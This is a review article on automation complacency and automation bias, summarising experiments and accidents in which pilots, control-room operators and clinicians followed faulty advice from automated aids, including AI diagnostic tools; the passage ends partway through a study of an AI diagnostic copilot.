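# Automation Complacency: Why People Under Work Pressure and Fatigue Leave Judgement to AI Tools Unchecked

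## What do automation complacency and automation bias mean, and how are they measured?

Automation complacency means monitoring or checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. Automation bias, a closely related problem, means using a decision aid's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. A decision aid is any automated system that gives a person advice, a diagnosis or a draft to act on, from a cockpit alarm to a chatbot. Psychologists first studied both problems in aviation, and later in process control and medicine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, automation bias persists with newer AI tools, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for the result.

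*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. A decision aid called AFIRA raised an alarm when it detected a fault, displayed a diagnosis and proposed a repair. Students could check the diagnosis in seconds by clicking on a tank, a flow meter or a graph of the past four minutes, which showed the reading for ten seconds. The experimenters had warned the students that AFIRA could fail and told them to cross-check it. Over 100 minutes, AFIRA diagnosed eleven faults correctly and failed to flag two more. For the fourteenth fault it displayed the wrong cause, and 74 percent of the 23 students in the analysis sent the wrong repair order.

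This doesn't necessarily mean that three-quarters of the students were complacent. Whether they checked, whether checking caught the error, and whether a check was worth the effort are separate questions with different answers. The students had two other tasks on the screen, and all of the aid's earlier diagnoses had been right.

### Where the terms come from

The term "complacency" came into the field from aviation safety reports, where it described crews who assumed that a system was working and stopped watching it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied it in the laboratory in 1993 as "automation-induced complacency". In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" for decisions that rely on an aid's advice without a thorough check of the other available information.

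*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on that line of work, distinguished two kinds of error. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error occurs when a person acts on wrong advice, either without testing it or despite contradictory information. In the Berlin simulation, the false diagnosis at the fourteenth fault could lead to a commission error. At the tenth fault AFIRA gave no alarm, and 80 percent of the students who had never seen it fail in training committed an omission error.

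People also miss events without automation, so researchers need a comparison group to tell how many omission errors to attribute to an automated aid. Skitka gave 80 undergraduates a simplified flight simulation, half of them with an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. The monitor failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students who had worked without it throughout.

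Someone prone to one of these errors is not necessarily prone to the other. Bahner and colleagues found that the students who accepted the false diagnosis had watched the system about as closely as the rest while no alarm was showing, and had missed no more of the unflagged faults. With 23 people, the study could have detected only a large difference, so this evidence is suggestive at best, but it counts against treating complacency as a fixed trait of a person. Researchers also disagree about how separate the two main concepts are. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), regard them as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part.

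### Four measures

The most direct way to measure checking is to record what a person looked at. The researcher decides in advance which readings are needed to verify a diagnosis, then logs how many of them the person opens before acting. If it takes four readings to confirm a leaking valve and the operator opens three, the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means the person accepted the diagnosis without looking at any evidence independent of the aid. In the Berlin experiment, the average score over the first nine faults was 0.60. Students who later caught the false diagnosis had averaged 0.89, and those who accepted it had averaged 0.49. AFIRA diagnosed all nine of those faults correctly, so the scores reflect the students' checking habits before the aid made an error.

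Such a score is only as good as the list of readings behind it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a revised version of the simulation and drew up two lists for each fault: a long one of readings that were relevant to the diagnosis, and a shorter one of readings that were strictly necessary to confirm it. Over three 40-minute blocks the operators opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings. Their inspection of the necessary ones held steady at 93.5 percent. With only the long list, the researchers would have reported growing complacency in people who had merely stopped opening readings they could do without. (Harder checks did suffer a little. Operators completed 97.6 percent of the necessary steps where two readings were enough, and 91.1 percent where they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible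 faults apart.)

A second, simpler measure is the rate of commission errors, which is how often people follow wrong advice planted by the experimenter. Skitka planted six wrong directives among the 100 events of her simulation. Her volunteers knew that the monitor was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so the right answer was clear whenever the monitor disagreed with the gauges or the map. On average they followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65 percent, and only one person followed none.

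This measure is closer to actual harm than a log of mouse clicks, but it lacks a natural baseline, because a person without an aid has no wrong advice to follow. To provide a comparison, Manzey and colleagues gave the same fault to a group who had to diagnose it by hand. Thirteen of those 14 people got it right, while 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. The fault was therefore not especially hard, and the wrong advice made people worse at diagnosing it.

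The rate of negative consultations records, at least in part, what the person would have thought without the advice, which neither of the previous measures does. A negative consultation occurs when a person changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one after seeing the aid's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction. If a pathologist first answered 30 percent, which was about right, and then answered 55 after seeing a prediction of 60, that would count as one negative consultation. The rate was about 7 percent, within the range of 6 to 11 percent that an earlier review had found in other branches of medicine.

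Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, because people who repeat an estimate after two weeks will not always give the same answer, even without advice. The measure also counts only right first judgements that became wrong after advice, so it leaves out the wrong ones that advice corrected. In this experiment the experts did better overall with the AI than without it.

The fourth measure, the weight of advice, suits numerical estimates and records how far a person moves towards the advice:

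weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and gives a final answer of 50, they have moved 10 of a possible 20 points, so the weight is 10/20 = 0.5. Staying at 40 gives a weight of 0, and adopting 60 gives 1. A final answer of 35 moves away from the advice and gives −5/20 = −0.25, while 65 overshoots it and gives 25/20 = 1.25. When the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. When the two are very close, small changes in the final answer cause large swings in the weight. For example, with a first estimate of 40 and advice of 41, a final answer of 43 gives a weight of 3.

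Many researchers clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, can hide the true size of the effect. An alternative formula divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. The result is always between 0 and 1, but it does not show the direction of the move. In the example above, a person who retreats from 40 to 35 scores 5/30, or about 0.17, and so does a person who moves towards the advice from 40 to about 43.3.

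On average, people move about 30 percent of the way towards outside advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a weight of about 0.54 for general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI tool. Whether 0.54 is too much depends on the quality of the advice. If a good adviser reached their estimate independently, going halfway is roughly the rational response. In the worked example, moving from 40 to 50 halves the error if the truth is 60 but creates an error of 10 points if the truth is 40, and the weight is 0.5 in both cases. The weight of advice measures influence, so identifying over-reliance (following an aid where it is wrong) or under-reliance (rejecting it where it is right) also requires knowing the right answer.

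### Why following wrong advice does not prove complacency

People who make a commission error have often, but not always, failed to check fully. In the 2008 experiment, 80 percent of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had skipped at least some of the readings that would have exposed it. In the 2012 experiment, 18 people followed the wrong diagnosis, but only seven of them had left the check incomplete. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so treating every error as a failure to check would misclassify more than half of them.

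Manzey and colleagues found a clue to what went wrong for those 11 in the time people spent on each reading. Operators who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted AFIRA, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Some may have looked at the number without taking it in. Others may have noticed the conflict and trusted the aid anyway, which is a decision about which source to trust and has little to do with attention. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a clear case of the latter. A nurse fetching Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, noticed that the screen of the dispensing cabinet did not match the patient's medication record. The nurse believed the screen, but the record was right. The patient received 300 mg of diltiazem, a heart drug, and had dangerously low blood pressure by the next morning.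 A reminder to check would not have helped, because the nurse had already seen both the screen and the record.

Neville Moray criticised early studies of complacency because they tended to infer it from missed failures. A reliable system needs few checks, and a person who checks it exactly as often as they should will still miss some failures that occur between checks. Suppose that a pump fails once in a thousand hours and that a failure takes an hour to do any damage. An operator who checks the pump every half-hour is doing the job properly. If an experimenter stages a failure that lasts five minutes, she will probably miss it, but it would be a mistake to call her complacent for that. On Moray's view, complacency can only be judged against a standard for the right amount of checking. He called behaviour that meets this standard "eutactic", and an operator can fall short of it by checking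 too much or too little.

The Berlin experiments used lists of readings to try to supply such a standard, an idea both teams credit to Moray. The lists address only part of his objection. Each one defines a complete check of one diagnosis, but how many diagnoses deserve a complete check depends on how the likely loss from an error compares with the time, effort and forgone work that the check takes. A score of 0.60 is therefore not obviously unreasonable, even though it falls short of full verification and of what the experimenters had asked for.

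Skitka's results are harder to excuse in this way. Her monitor gave correct directives 94 percent of the time, but her volunteers estimated about 82 percent. They believed that nearly one directive in five was wrong, and they knew that the gauges on the same screen were always right. Too much faith in the monitor's accuracy therefore cannot explain why they followed most of its wrong directives. They also had a tracking task, and checking the gauges may have disrupted it more than it seems. But to defend them on those grounds, we would need to know how much it did, which the experiment did not measure.

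### Do volunteers care enough to check?

One could object that the participants had nothing to lose. Skitka's students took part for course credit. The Berlin students received 40 or 70 euros for completing the study, and getting a valve wrong could not harm a real astronaut. People who do not care about an outcome put in little effort, so these results may not show how a pharmacist or a pilot would behave.

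*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), a review of research on AI systems that give reasons for their recommendations, provides the best support for this objection. It lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the positive studies recruited workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, who earn more the faster they finish, and asked them to make judgements they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more tested people with relevant expertise on tasks that were not part of their work. Three had experts do a task from their real jobs, and these found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on tasks from their own jobs.

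The pattern is striking, but the tally is rough, because the list of nine repeats one reference and the subgroups add up to ten. The bigger problem is that other factors vary with the stakes. Experts also know more, and can often see that a recommendation is wrong without special effort. Most of the positive studies asked for predictions about the future, which are harder than judgements about the present. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that a lack of incentive causes much of the bias in the literature, but expertise or easier tasks could produce the same pattern, and a count of 13 studies cannot separate these explanations.

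Some of the laboratory evidence also counts against the objection. The operators in the 2012 experiment opened 93.5 percent of the necessary readings, which suggests that they cared about the task, yet 18 of 42 still followed the wrong diagnosis. Errors of this kind also occur when the stakes are real. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a study of primary care in one Swedish region, covered 988 patients in whom software had diagnosed one of these two heart rhythm disorders from an electrocardiogram. The software was wrong in 89 patients, and physicians left 36 of those diagnoses uncorrected. As a result, 12 patients received anticoagulant drugs that they should not have had. However, the researchers worked retrospectively from patient records, so they could not tell whether a physician had skipped the trace or had read it and agreed with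 the software.

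## What have studies of pilots and control-room operators found?

NASA's reporting system for aviation incidents had listed complacency as a category since the 1970s, but for years no experiment had shown that automation makes people watch less closely, and some early evidence suggested that it doesn't. US aviation researchers gave volunteers a simulated air traffic control display with a computer aid that warned of possible conflicts between aircraft. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the results did not show that people with the aid were less alert than people without one, or worse at spotting the conflicts it missed.

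### Automation that fails at a steady rate

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment in which 24 adult volunteers did three flight-simulation tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and pumped fuel between tanks by hand, while an automated system monitored four gauges and corrected faults. When the system missed a fault, the volunteer had ten seconds to notice the stray pointer and press a key. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For half the volunteers, the system caught the same number in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9.

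*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. People whose automation varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while those whose automation failed at a constant rate stayed far below that. The gap opened after about 20 minutes, and Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the averages as 82 and 33 percent. When watching the gauges was the only task, people spotted the failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So the volunteers could watch the gauges well, but stopped doing so when other work competed for their attention. That may also explain the air traffic result, since monitoring the display was the main job there.

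The experimenters had told everyone to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also to watch for faults that the automation missed. A missed fault corrected itself after ten seconds, so the volunteers had little chance to learn how much they were missing. Neville Moray's objection applies here, since some of the low detection rate may reflect people following instructions. But both groups had the same instructions, and the group that was better at monitoring the gauges steered and managed fuel just as well. The other group could apparently have checked the gauges more without doing measurably worse at its other tasks.

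Surprisingly, within the constant group, people whose automation missed seven faults in ten minutes did not detect significantly more of them than people whose automation missed two. If people had been adjusting their checks to the real error rate, those with the less reliable automation should have watched much more closely. Parasuraman and colleagues had borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it and keep that attitude while the device behaves consistently. Their result fits this idea, but with only about six people at each level of reliability, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

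For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. The constant group improved but did not catch up with the others.

### What an aid gains and what it costs

All of Parasuraman's volunteers had automation, so comparing them could not show whether people would have done better without it. Skitka's experiment with 80 students included a group without automation. It became widely known through *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, her 1999 paper with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said that the gap between the groups should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpit design. The gap was large on the events that the monitor got wrong, but over the whole experiment, students with the monitor gave more correct responses than students without it. The breakdown below uses the averages that Skitka reported and figures calculated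 from them by subtraction.

| Events | Correct with the monitor | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct directive | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the monitor failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The monitor raised the number of correct responses by about 11 on the events it handled well and lowered it by about 6 on the other 12. If people had behaved the same way with a worse monitor, a rough estimate is that it would have stopped helping overall once it got about one event in five wrong. The unaided students' perfect score in the third row suggests that the scoring gave them those six events automatically, since they received no wrong directives to follow. In that case the table understates the monitor's overall benefit. The table also counts every event equally, although in a real cockpit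 one missed warning could matter more than many small successes.

The students with the monitor did no better at the tracking task than the students who watched the gauges themselves, and the two groups rated the experiment as equally difficult. This is indirect evidence against the defence that the students with the monitor skipped checks to protect their tracking.

### Pilots and the false engine fire

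In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers published a study of 25 professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens. The pilots flew a simulator in which several automated functions failed without warning, and they missed more than half of these failures. At another point, a message warned of an engine fire while the other engine indications remained normal. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to confirm a fire.

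Shutting down an engine may still have been a sensible precaution. An airliner can fly on its remaining engine, and ignoring a real fire could be fatal. What the pilots said afterwards is harder to explain in this way. When they described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to remember confirming signs that the simulator had never shown. Someone who knowingly acts on an uncertain warning has no need to remember evidence for it, so at least some of the pilots seem to have believed that they had checked. (Holding pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference, although those who already felt accountable double-checked more.)

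Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder's 2001 experiment on in-flight icing compared pilots' decisions with and without an aid. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for different responses, and a pilot can partly tell them apart by the feel of the aircraft. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, one aid told pilots which kind of icing they had, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots made better decisions with either aid when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than with no aid, even though the motion of the aircraft contradicted it. Their decisions suffered more with the aid that recommended an action.

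These results bear on the dispute over whether volunteers care enough to check, because the pilots were doing a task from their own profession. They also had the knowledge to recognise the contrary evidence, which rules out ignorance as a general explanation. The experiments do not fully answer the objection about stakes, since a simulated fire cannot kill anyone.

### How much of the job the aid does

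The icing experiment suggests that people check less when an aid takes over more of the work. Manzey and colleagues tested this with 56 engineering students in the Berlin life-support simulation. One group received only a diagnosis from AFIRA, and a second also received a list of the necessary actions. In a third group, AFIRA carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. The remaining 14 students diagnosed and repaired every fault by hand.

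Students with any of the three versions of the aid got almost every ordinary fault right at the first attempt, while those working by hand got 91 percent right. Students with the fullest version also sent their repair orders sooner, after an average of 21 seconds instead of 28. All three versions gave the same diagnosis, so these students had simply accepted it faster. On the most complicated faults, they looked at the necessary readings but often skipped the last part of the check, which was to adjust the system and watch how it responded.

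However, these students were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Five of the 14 did so, compared with six of the 14 who had received only a diagnosis and seven of the 14 who had also received the list of actions. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the aid that most reduced checking did not produce the most errors, which is a good reason to measure the two separately. When the experimenters removed the aids at the end, students who had used the fullest version controlled the oxygen level slightly less well than at the start, while the other aided groups had improved with practice.

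An earlier experiment by Bernd Lorenz and colleagues, with nearly the same simulation, found the opposite effect, with operators spending more time on cross-checks when they used the most automated aid. That aid carried out the repair unless the operator vetoed it. The veto period had a fixed length, so operators saved no time by confirming the diagnosis quickly. In the later Berlin experiment, the repair started as soon as the operator confirmed the diagnosis. This difference could explain the conflicting results, though Manzey and colleagues also point to strong practice effects in the earlier work. If it does, how much people check may depend less on how much of the job a machine performs than on what they gain by accepting its advice quickly.

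### Before and after the first failure

In a second experiment, 88 students used the fullest version of AFIRA. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All 88 then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed that final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

The early failure also changed how people checked while the aid was working properly. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. Their trust in AFIRA, rated on a ten-point scale, dropped sharply after the failure and recovered slowly as the aid made correct diagnoses. Their checking did not slacken as trust returned, at least within the two-hour session, so people's stated trust is a poor guide to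 whether they are still checking.

A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make the students more likely to make a mistake. Among those who had not seen a failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. The difference is too small to show that a longer run protects people, but it does not support the common assumption that each success makes the next error more likely.

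The overall error rate was also much lower than in the earlier Berlin experiments. About 20 percent of students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis here, compared with 43 percent in the experiment with three versions of AFIRA and about 75 percent in the 2008 study by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey. The rates differed this much even though all three experiments used similar simulations and engineering students who had been warned that the aid could fail, so no single figure should be quoted as the rate at which people follow a faulty machine.

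### Parasuraman and Manzey's attention model

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review offers an account of how operators can come to check an automated aid less without deciding to be careless. An operator starts with some tendency to rely on the aid, which depends on personal attitudes and on how reliable and consistent the aid appears. When other tasks need attention, the operator looks at the raw data less often or less closely. As long as the aid is right, faults still get repaired and the other tasks go better, so the operator has no reason to go back to checking as carefully as before and may check even less. Other researchers have called this process "learned carelessness".

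A failure reduces trust and increases checking, but only if the operator notices it. Someone who has stopped watching may miss the failure that would have prompted them to start checking again. This probably happened to Parasuraman's volunteers, whose missed faults disappeared after ten seconds.

The review concluded that the effect occurs in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. On this model, practice with a reliable aid could even make the effect worse, because people would mostly find that skipping the check did no harm. Results from the Berlin students who encountered a failure early suggest that practice has a different effect when it includes one.

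The Berlin data strongly support the model's claim that failures increase checking, but give weaker support to its claim that successes gradually reduce it. Students' trust rose with each block of correct diagnoses, but the share of necessary readings they opened hardly changed. They dropped only the unnecessary ones. The laboratory experiment lasted only an afternoon, which may be too short for the decline to appear, since habits on a real flight deck or in a control room form over months and years.

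Personal attitudes are also difficult to measure. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a review of complacency research, describes a questionnaire of 20 statements designed to identify people prone to complacency. One statement is that cash machines save people time compared with bank tellers. Some researchers classed everyone above their sample's median score as high in complacency potential and everyone below it as low. This method labels about half of any group as prone to complacency, however carefully its members check. Believing that cash machines save time is also reasonable, and is weak evidence of whether someone would verify an alarm.

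### Not looking, not seeing and not believing

The first Berlin experiment did not establish why 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis after opening every necessary reading. They may have failed to take in what they saw, or they may have understood it and decided to trust the aid.

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who had accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings, and four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. The other student described the contradiction accurately but gave no clear reason for having followed the aid anyway. Of the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis, 73 remembered the readings correctly.

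Three of the four students who had opened the readings but missed the error said that the nitrogen flow was normal. It was much too low, but the aid's wrong diagnosis implied a normal flow. Like the pilots who remembered signs of a fire, the three students reported what they would have seen if the aid had been right. Manzey and colleagues conclude that the four had stopped paying attention to the readings they opened. But the students were questioned after making their decision, so they may instead have taken in the number and then misremembered it to fit. The timing data from the first experiment favour inattention, because students who missed the error had not slowed down over the contradictory readings. Even so, four people are weak evidence for a general claim.

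If the explanation is right, conscious discounting accounted for only one error in 11 in these experiments. It may be more common when the contrary evidence is uncertain, because people then have more reason to believe the machine. The Berlin readings unambiguously contradicted the diagnosis, and the students had trained for hours to interpret them.

### Two accidents

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, in June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in a 1997 report that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had separated within about an hour of departure. The receiver began estimating the ship's position from speed and heading alone, without accounting for wind and current. It gave a brief alarm and then showed the change only in small letters on its display. The autopilot steered by these estimates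 for about 34 hours, and by then the ship was about 17 miles off course.

For more than a day, the officers plotted the GPS position on a chart every hour without comparing it with Loran-C, a separate radio-navigation system on board that would have revealed the error. On the last evening, the second officer failed to sight a buoy he expected to pass, but told the captain he had seen it and kept to the planned course. The accident therefore involved both kinds of failure: the officers did not check independent evidence, and one of them discounted evidence he had. The NTSB attributed the grounding to overreliance on the automated bridge system, poor training, flaws in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course.

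The officers' failure to compare the GPS position with Loran-C is a strong case of complacency, even by Moray's standard. The comparison would have taken a few minutes, they had dozens of opportunities to make it, and an error could mean losing the ship. The second officer's conduct is harder to judge without hindsight. We know that the buoy was missing because the ship was in the wrong place. But his GPS had been reliable on earlier voyages, so he could easily have thought it more likely that he had just failed to spot the buoy, though that would not excuse a false report. We also can't learn from an accident report how many other crews skipped the same comparison and arrived safely.

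In July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying had unintentionally put the automatic throttle into a mode that did not control airspeed. Three pilots were on the flight deck and the airspeed was on their displays, but it fell more than 30 knots below the target before the crew tried to abandon the landing. The flight data do not show what each pilot was looking at or expected to see. In 2014, the NTSB concluded that the crew likely monitored airspeed poorly because of expectancy, increased workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. How much each factor contributed cannot be determined from a single accident. The role of fatigue is especially uncertain, because in a Berlin experiment on sleep loss, tired operators checked the automated aid more than rested ones did.

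## How often do clinicians follow wrong computer advice?

Medical researchers can measure how often people follow a faulty aid better than accident investigators can, because they can give many clinicians the same case and control the computer's advice. *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) that concentrated on healthcare, is the source of two figures still used as base rates. It reports that negative consultations occur in 6 to 11 percent of cases and that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent, though both figures are easy to misread.

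### The old base rates

Kate Goddard's doctoral thesis gives the calculation behind the 26 percent. Her search, which ended in January 2010, found 74 relevant studies, but she judged only four good and similar enough to combine. In three, participants read electrocardiograms with or without a wrong computer interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in drug orders that were either computer-generated or handwritten. Participants given the computer's version gave 231 wrong answers out of 427, or 54 percent. Those without it gave 172 out of 407, or 42 percent.

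The 26 percent figure is a relative increase in an error rate that was already high, not the share of clinicians who follow wrong advice. In absolute terms, the wrong advice added about 12 wrong answers per hundred. The 95 percent confidence interval for the relative increase runs from 11 to 44 percent. It is probably too narrow, because 30 physicians in one of the studies gave 360 of the 834 answers, and answers from the same person tend to resemble each other.

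Goddard calls the figure for negative consultations the clearest measure of automation bias, but she did not pool the results because the studies mostly reported it in passing and had no control group. In one study, by Charles Friedman and colleagues, clinicians dropped a correct decision in favour of wrong advice in 6 percent of cases.

The 6 percent is a share of all cases, including those in which the advice was right or the clinician was wrong from the start, so it understates how often wrong advice leads clinicians to abandon a correct answer. If an aid is wrong in a fifth of cases and clinicians are right at first in half of those, this can happen in only 10 percent of all cases. A rate of 6 percent would then mean that clinicians switched to the wrong answer in six out of ten of the cases where they could.

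### Radiologists and a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

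When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced group was correct on 19.8 percent of images, the moderately experienced group on 24.8 percent and the very experienced group on 45.5 percent. (The 11 radiologists in the inexperienced group had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging.)

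The radiologists never graded the images without an AI suggestion, so we don't know how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. The grades also don't show whether a radiologist had studied the image and deferred to the AI, or had hardly looked. The team planned to use eye-tracking to study how radiologists reach decisions with AI (Radiological Society of North America [RSNA], 2023).

The results are even less useful for estimating how many errors an aid would cause in a hospital. That number depends on both how often the aid is wrong and how people respond when it is, and the researchers chose to make it wrong in 30 percent of the last 40 cases. A real system that was wrong in 3 percent of cases would give people a tenth as many opportunities to be misled, but the harm might not fall by as much, because people may check a more accurate aid less. In *Automation bias in electronic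 prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) argue that more accurate prescribing software could leave clinicians less able to catch the errors that remain.

A large trial of real AI in breast screening had much better results. The Swedish MASAI trial, described in Sánchez's (2026) review of clinical AI, *Augmentation or erosion?*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and had 44 percent less reading work. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. These totals don't measure how often radiologists followed wrong AI advice, but they show that the rate at which people follow planted mistakes in an experiment is a poor predictor of an aid's overall effect.

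Studies of electrocardiograms come closer to measuring a rate in practice. In the Swedish primary care study, physicians left 40 percent of the wrong software diagnoses uncorrected. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites another study in which clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation about a quarter of the time. These figures probably overstate the software's influence, since some physicians would have misread the trace without it.

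### Physicians with AI training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in AI would resist its errors. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

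Those physicians averaged 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a confidence interval from about 8 to 20. The training didn't fully protect the physicians, but the trial can't show whether it helped because both groups had taken it.

The difference also doesn't isolate the harm done by bad advice, because the physicians who received it missed out on the error-free AI advice given to the control group. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the average on the three flawed cases must have been about 62 percent, which is 23 points below the control group's average. Suppose the physicians would have scored 75 percent on those cases without AI. Then bad advice lowered their average by 13 points, and the lack of good advice accounts for the other 10. If they would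 have scored 62 percent unaided, the bad advice did no harm.

The trial had no unaided group, so it can't settle this. A US trial of GPT-4 led by Ethan Goh did have one, and access to the model barely changed physicians' scores. That suggests the lost help may be small, although the cases and the physicians were different. The full difference may be the relevant figure for a hospital that wants to know how much an error in its software will affect clinicians' performance, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs the comparison with no aid.

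### What clinicians would have decided anyway

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, recorded participants' diagnoses before showing them any advice. In Sweden, 259 primary care physicians and medical students looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums for 30 seconds each and classified each eardrum as normal, acutely infected or having fluid behind it. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with diagnostic probabilities they believed came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities, which pointed to the wrong diagnosis for three photographs.

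Before seeing the advice, participants had given 322 correct answers on those three photographs. They changed 174 of them, or 54 percent, to wrong ones. Some of these changes would have happened without the aid, because participants also changed 44 of their 455 wrong answers to correct ones, against its advice. Roughly one answer in ten therefore seems to have changed for reasons unrelated to the aid. The rate also depends heavily on the denominator, since the 174 switches are only 3 percent of all 5,439 pairs of answers.

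The aid raised overall accuracy across the 21 photographs from 64 to 75 percent. Accuracy rose from 67 to 83 percent where the advice was right and fell from 41 to 25 percent where it was wrong. Because the gain and the loss were both 16 points, an aid with these effects would do more good than harm as long as it was right more than half the time. This assumes that all errors are equally serious and that people would react to a less accurate aid in the same way.

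An experiment on wound assessment tested an aid at that break-even point. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether moisture had softened the skin at the edge of a wound. Participants first judged images alone and then judged six with an AI recommendation, making 1,338 assisted decisions in all. The researchers had not told them that the aid could be wrong. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an earlier paper by Kücking, Hübner and colleagues on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that half the recommendations were wrong. Correct recommendations made decisions much better and incorrect ones made them worse, while the overall effect of introducing the AI was unclear.

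Kücking and colleagues describe participants as ten times more likely to decide correctly when the recommendation was correct. This is an odds ratio of ten, which would raise a 50 percent chance of a correct answer to about 91 percent. Averages in the earlier paper imply that participants agreed with about 39 percent of wrong recommendations. Someone answering yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would agree with half, so the 39 percent figure is not evidence of automation bias by itself. The evidence for bias is that participants did worse with wrong advice than they had done alone.

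*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) distinguishes errors that doctors made by following AI advice from errors they would have made anyway. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested possible diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only 140 of them. The researchers used the other 120 to count how often an unaided doctor reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI.

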